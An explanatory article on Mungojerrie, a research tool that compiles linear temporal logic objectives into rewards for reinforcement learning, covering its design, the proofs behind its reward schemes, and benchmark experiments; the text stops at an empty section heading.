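# Mungojerrie: a software tool for reinforcement learning from linear-time objectives

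## What Mungojerrie does and how it is built

Mungojerrie is a research tool for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The user supplies a model of an environment and a formal statement of what the agent should do over a run that never ends. Mungojerrie turns the statement into rewards, trains an agent on them, and then computes the probability that the agent's learned behaviour satisfies the statement. Computer scientists Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak, of the universities of Twente, Colorado Boulder and Liverpool, built it mainly to test different ways of producing the rewards.

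Rewards are hard to design. Usually a person writes them by hand, such as a point for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting a wall, and the agent pursues the points whether or not that achieves what the designer intended. Long-run goals are especially easy to get wrong. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two strategies that show the problem, which can be illustrated with a robot that must keep returning to its charger forever. The first strategy brings the robot back every tenth step. Under the second, there is a 50% chance that the robot is at the charger at every step and a 50% chance that it never gets there. With one point per visit, the second strategy earns 0.5 points a step on average and the first only 0.1, even though the first always satisfies the requirement and the second fails half the time.

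In the 2023 paper that presents Mungojerrie, Hahn, Perez and colleagues propose that the designer state the objective in a formal language and have a program "compile" it into rewards, much as programmers use a compiler instead of writing machine code. They call such a translation a reward scheme.

### The gambler

The paper's introductory example is a gambler who starts with 5 units of money and wants to reach 7. She may bet one, two or three units on each toss of a fair coin, as long as neither outcome would take her below 0 or above 7. She quits if her wealth falls to 1 more than once.

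The betting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions the agent can choose from in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Here the states are the eight levels of wealth, 0 to 7, and the actions are the stakes. The betting ends at 0 and 7, where the model stays in the same state forever so that every run is infinite.

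States also carry labels, and an objective can refer to nothing else. In this model the state 7 has the label "rich" and the state 1 has the label "poor". The gambler's objective is then a formula of Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite sequences:

$$\neg\text{poor}\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(\text{rich}\lor(\text{poor}\land \mathsf{X}(\neg\text{poor}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{rich}))\big)$$

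The operator U means "until", so $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ holds if $\psi$ is true at some point and $\varphi$ is true at every point before it. X means "at the next step". So the gambler must stay out of poverty until she either gets rich or becomes poor once and, from the next step on, stays out of poverty until she is rich. LTL also has F, "eventually", and G, "always". The robot's requirement would be G F charger, which means that at every point another visit to the charger lies ahead. The gambler's model has no action for quitting. A run that reaches 1 twice counts as a failure, even if the coin later takes her to 7.

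Every LTL formula expresses an omega-regular objective, meaning a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. Mungojerrie uses a Büchi automaton, which reads the labels step by step and accepts a run if the run takes certain marked transitions infinitely often. Four states are enough for the gambler: never yet poor, poor once, success and failure. The success state has a marked loop, so a run that gets there takes marked transitions forever after. The same acceptance condition can therefore express both the gambler's goal of reaching 7 and the robot's task, which never ends.

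The gambler's best stake can depend on both her current wealth and whether she has been poor before. Suppose she has 3 units. If she has never been poor, staking two does not reduce her chance of success, which is still 3/7 with best play afterwards. If she has already been poor once, the same stake lowers her chance to 5/14, because half the time it drops her to 1 unit and she can no longer succeed. The product, which is the MDP and the automaton run side by side, records both her wealth and whether she has been poor in each state. It has at most 8 × 4 = 32 states here, and a strategy that depends only on the current product state can be optimal. The satisfaction probability of a strategy is the probability that a run under it meets the objective, which in the product means taking marked transitions infinitely often.

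Mungojerrie learned a strategy that stakes two units at 5, three at 3 and one at 6. Writing $p_x$ for the chance of success from wealth $x$, this gives

$$p_5=\tfrac12+\tfrac12p_3,\qquad p_3=\tfrac12p_6,\qquad p_6=\tfrac12+\tfrac12p_5.$$

Substituting the third equation into the second gives $p_3=\tfrac14+\tfrac14p_5$. The first then becomes $p_5=\tfrac58+\tfrac18p_5$, so $p_5=5/7$, the figure that Hahn and colleagues report.

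No strategy beats the learned one. The bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 5, and because she has to keep betting until she reaches 0 or 7, she ends at one or the other with probability 1. Seven times her chance of ending at 7 must therefore equal 5, so that chance is 5/7, or about 0.714, whatever she does. The rule about poverty can only lower this figure, and the learned strategy avoids the loss because it never visits 1. A gambler who always stakes one unit does worse. She reaches 7 before 1 with probability 2/3, and after a first visit to 1 she has a 1/12 chance of reaching 7 without a second. Her total chance is 25/36, or about 0.694, so a learner working from coin tosses has to detect a difference of two percentage points.

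### Rewards, Q-learning and what makes a scheme good

The three equations use the odds of the coin. A reinforcement learner does not have them; it sees only which state comes next and what reward it gets. Its usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted reward

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\Big],$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the step taken at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the tool's manual, University of Colorado Boulder's *Mungojerrie*, the default for $\gamma$ is 0.99999. A reward a thousand steps away then still counts for 99% of its value, which suits objectives about the long run.

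The basic learning method in the tool is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. After each step, from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new one computed from the latest step, and the learning rate $\alpha$ (0.1 by default) is the fraction of that gap each update closes. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never estimates the coin's odds. In Mungojerrie, the states in the table are product states, and the rewards depend on which automaton transitions the agent triggers. With the scheme from the 2018 paper, the table entries approximate satisfaction probabilities, so the entry for staking two units at the start should approach 5/7.

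Hahn and colleagues want a reward scheme to be faithful, meaning that maximising reward also maximises the probability of meeting the objective, and effective, meaning that agents trained on it reach optimal behaviour quickly. One can try to prove faithfulness for all finite MDPs at once, because a strategy's expected reward and satisfaction probability in a given MDP do not depend on how the strategy was found. The proofs typically require the scheme's parameters to be close enough to some limit. Effectiveness depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the problem. For example, a scheme that gives a single reward at the end of a very long corridor may be faithful, but an agent may take millions of steps before it receives that reward. Finding out how well a scheme works in practice therefore requires running it, preferably on many models and with more than one learner, and Mungojerrie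 is designed to make this easy.

### From input files to a verdict

Mungojerrie first reads a model written in the language of PRISM, a well-known probabilistic model checker (a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from a fully known model), so users can reuse existing PRISM benchmarks. The gambler model takes about fifteen lines: one variable for her wealth, the two labels, and a line for each size of stake with its outcomes and their probabilities. A model may also have a second player who tries to make the objective fail, which makes it a stochastic game. Programmers can also build a model with the tool's internal functions instead of the PRISM language.

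The user then specifies the objective, either as an automaton in the Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format, a common text format for such machines, or as an LTL formula. Mungojerrie sends formulas to an external translator (Spot, Owl, or a bundled plugin for the model checker ePMC). Internally, it converts every acceptance condition it supports to a parity condition. Each transition has a number, called its priority, and the automaton accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd. For a Büchi automaton, accepting transitions have priority 1 and the others have priority 0.

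The central component is the interpreter, which connects the agent to the model and the automaton. Its interface resembles that of OpenAI Gym, a widely used convention in which the agent submits an action and receives an observation and a reward. The interpreter tracks the current model state and automaton state separately and updates both after each action, so learning doesn't require building the full product of the model and the automaton. Some automata allow a choice of transitions, in which case the agent chooses both an action in the model and the automaton's next transition. This works only if the automaton is good for MDPs, which means that in any MDP an agent can make these choices step by step without lowering the best achievable probability of acceptance. A general Büchi automaton may require a guess about the future that no agent could make reliably.

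Then the agent trains, by default for 20,000 episodes of 30 steps each. Mungojerrie comes with four learners:

- Q-learning, as above.
- Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables to counter the overestimates that come from taking the maximum of noisy values.
- Sarsa(λ), which learns from the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each correction back over recent steps.
- Differential Q-learning, which maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

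The first three learners also handle games. None of the four contains anything about automata or temporal logic, because the interpreter implements the reward scheme. Hahn and colleagues separated learners from reward schemes so that adding one would not require rewriting the other. The separation also lets a researcher hold the learner fixed, change the scheme, and attribute any difference in results to the scheme.

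After training, Mungojerrie fixes the agent's choices according to the learned table. This leaves a Markov chain, a process with no decisions, and the tool's model checker computes the chain's satisfaction probability. For the gambler, that means solving the three equations above. The checker uses the full model, including transition probabilities, so its result does not depend on the agent's estimates. The checker can also work without any learning, by building the product explicitly, finding the regions where the agent can stay forever and keep taking accepting transitions, and maximising the probability of reaching one. This gives the highest satisfaction probability any strategy could achieve, which a researcher can compare with that of the learned strategy.

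A strategy that picks any action with the highest value can fail to satisfy the objective, as Hahn and colleagues described in 2018. For example, a product may have one state and two actions that both return to it, where only the first takes an accepting transition. Both actions have the value 1, because an agent that takes the second can still take the first later, but an agent that always takes the second never satisfies the objective. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among all actions whose values are within a small tolerance of the best, so in this example the accepting transition recurs forever with probability 1. In games, the checker by default also lets the opponent switch to the best possible counter-strategy, so a learned strategy is not rated higher for having trained against a weak opponent.

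The manual from the University of Colorado Boulder includes a small worked example. The objective, (F G x) ∨ (G F y), requires that either x holds forever from some point on or y holds infinitely often. The model has 16 nodes, the translated automaton has 9 states, and their product has 48 nodes. In under a second, the checker finds that the best satisfaction probability is 1. Q-learning with the default 20,000 episodes finds a strategy that achieves this probability in about three seconds. The checker can also show when an agent needs more training. After only 5,000 episodes, the learned strategy has a satisfaction probability of 0.5, and another 5,000 episodes starting from the saved Q-table raise it to 1. With a handmade three-state automaton instead of the translated one, 700 episodes are enough. Each learning result comes from a single run with a fixed random seed, so these figures don't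 establish how fast the method is in general.

### Limits of version 1.1

Mungojerrie handles only finite models and stores each one as an explicit graph, state by state. It does not use the compressed representations that let some model checkers handle enormous state spaces, and a model with ten variables of ten values each can have ten billion states. All four learners keep tables, which grow in the same way. A user could attach a neural-network learner through the interface, but the tool does not come with one.

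A game can have at most two players, and a model must have a single initial state and no dead ends. Mungojerrie also accepts branching decision processes, in which one entity can turn into several, but for these it only minimises expected cost and does not support omega-regular objectives.

Version 1.1 does not support automata with generalised acceptance conditions, such as several sets of transitions that a run must each visit infinitely often. Users must first convert such automata, which usually adds states. Nondeterministic automata must have a Büchi condition. According to the manual, automata used for games must be deterministic. According to the 2023 paper, they can belong to a somewhat wider class, automata whose choices an agent can resolve step by step in any game.

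Mungojerrie does not check whether a user-written automaton is good for MDPs, so the user must ensure that it is. Some translators guarantee this property for the automata they produce. Without it, the best achievable probability in the product could be lower than the true optimum, and the agent would then learn a suboptimal policy. The tool would not overstate the agent's success, because any run the automaton accepts does satisfy the objective. But the mistake would be hard to notice, because the model checker uses the same automaton and would compute the same low probability.

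### History and authorship

Hahn and colleagues used Mungojerrie in 2018 for the experiments in their first paper on the subject. As its reference for the software, that paper cites T. S. Eliot's *Old Possum's Book of Practical Cats*, a book of poems in which Mungojerrie is one of a pair of thieving cats. The 2018 version already read PRISM and HOA files, had a Gym-like interface and checked its results with a model checker. Trivedi announced a beta release in June 2021, and the six described version 1.0 that year. Their paper on version 1.1 appeared in April 2023 at TACAS, a European conference on tools for building and analysing systems.

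The US National Science Foundation and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme helped fund the work. In its grant abstract, the NSF describes the goal as faithful and effective translations from logic to reward, with the success of an open-source tool as the measure of whether the theory reaches practice.

The papers list the six names alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did what, and no breakdown of who wrote which part of the code has been published. Somenzi is the corresponding author of the 2023 paper. Trivedi's part is documented mainly through talks and supervision. According to a seminar notice, University of Colorado Boulder's *Stats Optimization and Machine Learning Seminar Ashutosh Trivedi* (2019), Trivedi presented the tool's original reward scheme in Boulder in September 2019. Trivedi, Somenzi and Perez (2022) presented the approach in a joint talk, *An Automata-Theoretic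 Approach to Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, at VardiFest, an event in honour of the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Perez joined the project as a student. The web page of Trivedi's group, University of Colorado Boulder's *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, lists Perez as an undergraduate researcher under Trivedi and Somenzi from 2018 to 2020 and as a doctoral graduate of the group in 2025.

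Version 1.1 appears to be the latest release, but work with the tool has continued. In March 2026, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), including Somenzi and Trivedi, published a method for learning from average rewards and listed the Mungojerrie site as the location of their implementation. Their program also tracks the model and the automaton separately, without building their product, and uses Differential Q-learning.

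## From formula to reward: what has been proved

In 2014 Sadigh, Kim and colleagues were the first to teach a model-free learner an omega-regular objective. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has exactly one run for each label sequence. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular objective, unlike deterministic Büchi automata. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs $(B_i,G_i)$ of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in $G_i$ infinitely often and transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the agent for transitions in $G_i$ and penalised it for transitions in $B_i$, using one pair at a time. They claimed that if some strategy meets the objective with probability 1, then the rewards from some pair lead the agent to such a strategy, provided the penalty is large enough relative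 to the reward and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Hahn and colleagues refuted this in 2018 with a model of four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label $g_0$, the other cell in its column has the label $g_1$, and the opposite corner has the label $b$, for bad. In every cell the agent can rest, or it can go, which moves it along the row with probability $p$ and along the column with probability $1-p$. The objective is

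$$(\mathsf{F\,G}\,g_0\lor\mathsf{F\,G}\,g_1)\land\mathsf{G}\,\neg b,$$

so the agent must end up staying in $g_0$ or staying in $g_1$, and must never visit $b$. This is easy: go once, then rest forever. That strategy succeeds with probability 1.

The rewards from a single pair favour only one of the two resting places. With the pair for $g_0$, an agent that lands on $g_1$ does better by leaving, even though leaving takes it to $b$ with probability $p$ and back to the start with probability $1-p$. Its chance $x$ of ending up on $g_0$ satisfies

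$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The pair for $g_1$ gives $1/(1+p)$ by the same reasoning. At $p=1/2$ both values equal 2/3, so the agent fails a third of the time at a task it could always complete.

Switching to a Büchi automaton and giving one point for every accepting transition also fails because, as with the charging robots, frequent acceptance can outweigh a risk of failure.

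### Automata that an agent can steer

Büchi automata can express every omega-regular objective if they are nondeterministic, which leaves the agent a choice of transitions. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such automata are safe to use by comparing two probabilities. $P_{\text{sem}}$ is the highest probability, over all strategies, that the model produces a label sequence for which the automaton has some accepting run, even if finding that run would require knowing the future. $P_{\text{syn}}$ is the highest probability of acceptance in the product, where the agent must choose transitions as it goes. $P_{\text{syn}}\le P_{\text{sem}}$ always holds, and an automaton is good for MDPs if the two are equal in every finite MDP.

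Their example of a bad automaton accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but it must guess each letter before reading it, and a wrong guess ends the run. If a fair coin produces the letters, $P_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 and $P_{\text{syn}}$ is 0.

Moshe Vardi noted in 1985 that a limited amount of guessing is harmless when the environment is purely random, with no opponent to exploit a guess. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata rely on this. They have an initial part with no accepting transitions and a deterministic final part, and the agent decides when to jump to the final part. The usual construction starts from an ordinary Büchi automaton. The new automaton's initial part tracks the set of states the original could be in, and at the jump the agent guesses which subset to follow. The final part tracks this subset and a second set, the states reached through an accepting transition since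 the last reset. When the two sets become equal, the new automaton takes an accepting transition and empties the second set.

Not every limit-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, where it stays, and the objective is F G room1 ∨ F G room2. The agent always succeeds if it can jump after the toss, but only half the time if the automaton forces it to commit to a room beforehand. The standard constructions allow the agent to wait.

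The jump is still a problem for a learner, because an original automaton with 10 states can give it up to $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ subsets to choose from, and the agent may not be able to undo a bad choice. A model checker can easily find the right jump by working backwards from the regions where acceptance is certain, but a model-free learner has to try them. Hahn and colleagues therefore designed slim Büchi automata, which offer at most two transitions for a label. A slim automaton tracks the two sets from the start. At each step the agent either continues as usual or takes an accepting transition that discards everything except the second set, which then becomes the first set.

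To show that slim automata are good for MDPs, Hahn and colleagues used a simulation game. One player, the spoiler, picks a letter and moves through automaton B. The other, the duplicator, responds with a move on the same letter in automaton A, without knowing the spoiler's later moves. A simulates B if the duplicator can guarantee that A's run is accepting whenever B's is. Suppose A simulates B and both accept the same sequences. If B is good for MDPs, then A is too, because an agent can take the best strategy for B and use the duplicator's responses to choose transitions in A. Hahn and colleagues proved that the slim automaton simulates the limit-deterministic one and accepts the same sequences as the original.

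Building a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton from an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case. A substantially faster general method would contradict known lower bounds on model checking.

### The bundled translator

Mungojerrie's plugin for ePMC, which Hahn and colleagues described in detail in 2023, uses the same game to keep automata small. It calls Spot to translate an LTL formula into an ordinary Büchi automaton. It can then build a slim automaton from the result, or build a limit-deterministic one and shrink it, for example by merging equivalent states and removing unreachable ones.

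The automaton from Spot is often smaller than even the shrunken version, but it may not be good for MDPs. The plugin therefore uses a simulation game to check whether Spot's automaton simulates the limit-deterministic one. If it does, the plugin can keep Spot's automaton. The test is stricter than necessary, so an automaton that fails it may still be good for MDPs.

The test can be too strict for the objective (G F a) ∨ (G F b). In one automaton for this objective, the agent must at some point commit to either "a recurs" or "b recurs". The spoiler wins by waiting for the commitment and then producing only the other letter. But in a finite MDP under a fixed memoryless strategy, a run eventually settles, with probability 1, into a set of states that it never leaves and in which every possible transition recurs. The agent can wait for this to happen before committing. Hahn and colleagues defined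 a more lenient game in which the spoiler must make a single announcement that the run has settled and give information about which transitions will recur. The duplicator can then win with this automaton. If every game the plugin tries fails, it uses the limit-deterministic automaton.

### The limit-reachability scheme

With a suitable automaton, the remaining problem is to reward acceptance without rewarding how often accepting transitions occur. The 2018 solution adds one state to the product, a sink where the episode ends. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and receives a reward of 1, which is the only reward it can earn. With probability $\zeta$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to 1, the run continues as normal.

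Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of reaching the sink. The robot that returns to its charger every tenth step keeps taking accepting transitions until one leads to the sink, so it scores 1. The robot with a 50% chance of never reaching the charger scores 0.5, however often it visits the charger otherwise.

Hahn and colleagues proved that for every finite MDP and every suitable limit-deterministic automaton, there is a threshold $\zeta'<1$ such that, for all $\zeta>\zeta'$, any strategy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of meeting the objective.

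The proof compares two numbers for each memoryless strategy $\sigma$ in the product: the probability $a_\sigma$ that a run is accepting, and the probability $p_\sigma$ of reaching the sink. If a run settles in a region with an accepting transition, it takes that transition again and again and reaches the sink with probability 1. If it settles in a region without one, it can no longer reach the sink. The two numbers can therefore differ only because of accepting transitions that the agent takes before the run settles. The chance that $k$ such transitions lead to the sink is $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$. If $f_\sigma$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles, then

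$$a_\sigma\;\le\;p_\sigma\;\le\;a_\sigma+(1-\zeta)f_\sigma.$$

A finite product has only finitely many memoryless strategies, and one of them is optimal. Let $\delta$ be the gap in acceptance probability between an optimal memoryless strategy and the best suboptimal one, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest value of $f_\sigma$. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}<\delta$, the error is too small to make a suboptimal strategy rank above an optimal one. Because the automaton is good for MDPs, an optimal strategy in the product is also optimal for the original problem.

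Suppose one path has 20 accepting transitions and then leads to a dead end. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but its score is $1-\zeta^{20}$, which is about 0.88 at $\zeta=0.9$ and 0.18 at $\zeta=0.99$. Suppose the only alternative succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails, and so scores 0.5. The agent would wrongly choose the first path at $\zeta=0.9$ and correctly choose the alternative at $\zeta=0.99$. The two scores are equal at $\zeta\approx 0.966$. The inequality in the proof requires $20(1-\zeta)<0.5$, or $\zeta>0.975$, which is only slightly stricter than necessary here.

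If the alternative succeeded with probability 1, every $\zeta$ would work in principle, since no doomed path can score exactly 1. Any $\zeta$ also works for the gambler, because her failing runs never include an accepting transition, so her score equals her satisfaction probability.

Raising $\zeta$ makes rewards rarer. The agent takes $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions on average before it gets a reward, which is 10 at $\zeta=0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

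### Seven other schemes

The dense limit-reachability scheme addresses this delay. It keeps the sink but pays 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the transition leads there. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes*, showed that this does not change which strategies are best. Each accepting transition has a chance of $1-\zeta$ of ending the episode, which can end in the sink only once, so

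$$\Pr(\text{sink})=(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of accepting transitions}].$$

The expected total reward is therefore the original scheme's score multiplied by the constant $1/(1-\zeta)$. The new scheme rewards frequency no more than the original does, because each reward comes with a chance of ending the episode.

A discount can also replace the random ending, because multiplying all later rewards by $\zeta$ after each accepting transition gives the same expected total. This is essentially the multi-discounted scheme, which Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues had devised separately. That scheme gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ for an accepting transition and discounts later rewards by $\gamma_B$, while other transitions give no reward and use the ordinary discount factor $\gamma$. In expectation, dense limit-reachability is a scaled version of this scheme.

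As the two discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_B$ approach 1, $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ must go to 0. In the charging robot example, with Mungojerrie's defaults of $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, the robot that returns every tenth step scores about 0.99 and the unreliable one scores 0.5. If $\gamma$ were also 0.99, the reliable robot's score would fall to about 0.1, and the agent would learn the wrong strategy.

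The table lists the seven alternatives to limit-reachability in version 1.1, as Hahn and colleagues describe them.

| Scheme | Rule | Automaton | Hyperparameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-discounted | Accepting transitions pay $1-\gamma_B$ and discount by $\gamma_B$; others pay 0 and discount by $\gamma$ | Good-for-MDPs Büchi | $\gamma_B,\gamma$ | Faithful for suitable values close to 1 |
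| Dense limit-reachability | Accepting transitions pay 1 and lead to a sink with probability $1-\zeta$ | Good-for-MDPs Büchi | $\zeta,\gamma$ | Faithful for values close enough to 1 |
| Parity | With $k$ priorities, a transition of priority $i$ leads to a sink with probability $\varepsilon^{k-i}$, paying +1 if $i$ is odd and −1 if it is even | Deterministic parity | $\varepsilon$ | Faithful for small enough $\varepsilon$, in MDPs and two-player games |
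| Priority tracker | After a random wait, a gadget tracks the highest priority so far; if it is odd, each recurrence leads to a rewarded sink with probability $\varepsilon$ | Deterministic parity | $\varepsilon,\gamma$ | Faithful for small $\varepsilon$ and large $\gamma$, in MDPs only |
| Lexicographic | The agent "cashes in" accepting transitions for several ranked objectives; with probability $1-\zeta$ this pays a sum weighted by powers of $f$ and ends the episode | Good-for-MDPs Büchi, one per objective | $\zeta,f,\gamma$ | Respects the ranking for suitable values |
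| Average | Accepting transitions pay 1; the agent can reset the automaton for a penalty $c<0$ | Good-for-MDPs Büchi | $c$ | Faithful for absolute liveness objectives in communicating MDPs |
| Reward on accept | Accepting transitions pay 1; in the Rabin version, one pair supplies rewards and penalties | Büchi or Rabin | $\gamma$ | None |

Reward on accept is the unfaithful scheme from the start of this section, which the tool includes for comparison.

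The parity scheme is needed for games because good-for-MDPs automata are not enough there. An opponent can wait for the agent to commit to one of the automaton's choices and then exploit it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) instead uses deterministic parity automata, which have no such choices. Because the scheme uses powers of $\varepsilon$, the highest recurring priority usually decides the outcome. With three priorities and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a transition of priority 2 ends the episode with probability 0.01 and one of priority 1 with probability 0.0001. A run that alternates between them forever ends in the losing sink about 99% of the time, which is correct because its highest recurring priority is even. But a run with only priority 1 transitions lasts 10,000 steps on average before any reward arrives.

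The priority tracker needs only the first power of $\varepsilon$. It waits for a random time, so that the run has probably settled, and then moves up whenever a higher priority occurs. It fails if the opponent can see its state. Hahn and colleagues gave a small game in which only the opponent moves and the agent should always win, because the highest recurring priority is either 3 or 1. The opponent repeats a transition of priority 3 until the tracker records it, then moves permanently to a part of the game where only priority 1 occurs. The tracker still requires another 3, so the agent never gets its reward.

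The lexicographic scheme is for ranked objectives. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ranking critical requirements first, functional ones second and everything else third. The agent should maximise the probability of satisfying the first objective, then, among the strategies that do so, maximise the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. The factor $f$ must be large enough to keep the agent from sacrificing a higher-ranked objective for a lower-ranked one. If giving up one percentage point on the first of two objectives would raise the probability of satisfying the second from 0 to 1, $f$ has to exceed roughly 100.

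*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) presents the average scheme, which is for an agent that learns in one continuous run, without being reset to the initial state. The scheme requires an absolute liveness objective, one that the agent can still meet after any finite beginning. G F charger qualifies, but "never visit the trap" does not. The MDP must also be communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions no mistake is permanent, so the agent cannot gain a higher frequency of accepting transitions by risking permanent failure. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to weakly communicating MDPs, where some states may not be reachable from the others.

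### What the guarantees leave open

The limit-reachability theorem guarantees that a good $\zeta$ exists but does not give its value. The threshold depends on $\delta$ and $f_{\max}$, which depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. If the best two strategies differ by 0.01 and a run can take 50 accepting transitions before it settles, the proof requires $\zeta>0.9998$, which means an average of more than 5,000 accepting transitions per reward. Setting $\zeta$ too low may produce the wrong strategy, but raising it makes rewards rarer and can make learning very slow. Yang, Littman and Carbin later proved that for general LTL objectives no finite number of samples is enough to guarantee a near-optimal strategy.

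The discount factor raises the same difficulty. Kazemi and colleagues point out that how close to 1 it must be also depends on the unknown model. Hahn and colleagues cite a bound that is sufficient for any model of a given size, but it is extremely close to 1 even for small models. With two states and probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, it is about 0.999992, which is above Mungojerrie's default. Much lower values often work, but the bound can't be used to show that they will work for a particular model.

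Without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck on a wrong value. Hahn and colleagues describe a state with one risky action and another that returns to the same state. A lucky streak can push the estimate for the risky action close to 1, although its true value is below 3/4. The estimate for the other action then rises to match, and without discounting it can never come down again. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning avoids this by requiring a discount factor below 1 and a learning rate that shrinks over time in a particular way. Mungojerrie's default learning rate is a constant 0.1, so the theorem does not cover a default run, and users still need to check the learned strategy afterwards.

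Faithfulness also concerns only the formula, which may not express what the designer wants. A robot that returns to its charger every ten thousand steps satisfies G F charger, as does one that returns every ten, and without discounting both score 1 under limit-reachability. If the battery lasts a hundred steps, the designer has to include that limit in the formula.

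## Experiments comparing reward schemes and automata

Hahn and colleagues have tested reward schemes in Mungojerrie since 2018. They almost always train an agent on a small model, then use the model checker to compute the probability that the learned strategy satisfies the objective. The agent's own estimate of this probability can be wrong. In an early test on a three-way duel, Q-learning estimated 0.42 for a strategy whose true probability was 0.397.

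### The benchmarks

Hahn and colleagues started in 2018 with 21 models of 3 to 122 states, paired with automata of 1 to 25 states. Some are standard exercises in reinforcement learning. In the "windy" models, which come from a well-known textbook, wind pushes the agent off course as it crosses a grid. In the "frozen" models it has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, and on the smaller lake, with 16 cells, even the best strategy succeeds with probability only 0.823. Other tasks make more use of temporal logic. In one grid, the agent has to gather coupons of three kinds, and of the two kinds of penalty it may incur no more than one. The "slalom" objective is

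$$\mathsf{G}(p\to\mathsf{X\,G}\,\neg q)\land\mathsf{G}(q\to\mathsf{X\,G}\,\neg p),$$

so an agent that has visited $p$ must stay away from $q$ from the next step on, and the reverse.

Reinforcement learning found the maximum satisfaction probability on all 21 models, and the model checker confirmed it. The maximum is 1 on 19 of them, so the collection is a weak test of how high $\zeta$ must be: limit-reachability works in principle with any $\zeta$ when some strategy is certain to succeed.

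The 2019 version of the paper added larger models, and size was a poor guide to difficulty. A mutual exclusion protocol (a set of rules that stops several processes from using the same resource at once) had a product of 780,504 states, and Q-learning solved it in under four seconds. A grid with two agents had a product of only 62,207 states but took 12 minutes and 300,000 episodes. The researchers changed at least one default setting for 15 of the 24 models in that version.

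By 2023 Mungojerrie came with more than 100 benchmarks. Its example files include the case studies for *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. One case study, "adverse", has two long connected chains, one of them misleading. In another, "busyRing", the agent completes the strategy of a circuit that decides whose request to serve next.

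Every benchmark has to be small enough for the model checker to compute the true answer that the learned results are compared with. A user who had a model that small and knew its transition probabilities could compute the best strategy directly. The experiments therefore test learning on problems that don't need it, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to larger or unknown environments.

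### Early rewards on the wrong path

In "deferred", one of the 2018 models, the agent makes a single decision, between two chains of 20 states. The decoy chain has accepting transitions throughout but leads to states with none, so a run that takes it always fails. The safe chain has none until its end, where the agent can take accepting transitions forever.

Hahn and colleagues trained agents with limit-reachability at different values of $\zeta$, the probability that a run continues after an accepting transition. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and each data point is the average of five runs. At low values of $\zeta$, the learned strategy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. This probability jumped to 1 as $\zeta$ approached 1.

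In theory, low values of $\zeta$ should also have worked, but they can leave only a tiny gap between the two chains' scores. If the decoy has 20 accepting transitions, it scores $1-\zeta^{20}$, or 0.9992 at $\zeta=0.7$, while the safe chain scores 1. Mungojerrie chooses at random between actions with nearly equal values, so half the runs enter the decoy. With exact values and the current default tolerance of 1%, the tool would start to distinguish the two actions at about $\zeta=0.79$. Real estimates are noisy, so a learner may need a higher $\zeta$. At $\zeta=0.9999$, the agents' estimate for the decoy had fallen to its true satisfaction probability, 0.

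Numerical precision sets a separate threshold for $\zeta$, so a user can't rely on the theorem to choose it, even in the easy case where some strategy always succeeds.

### Does it help to pay for every accepting transition?

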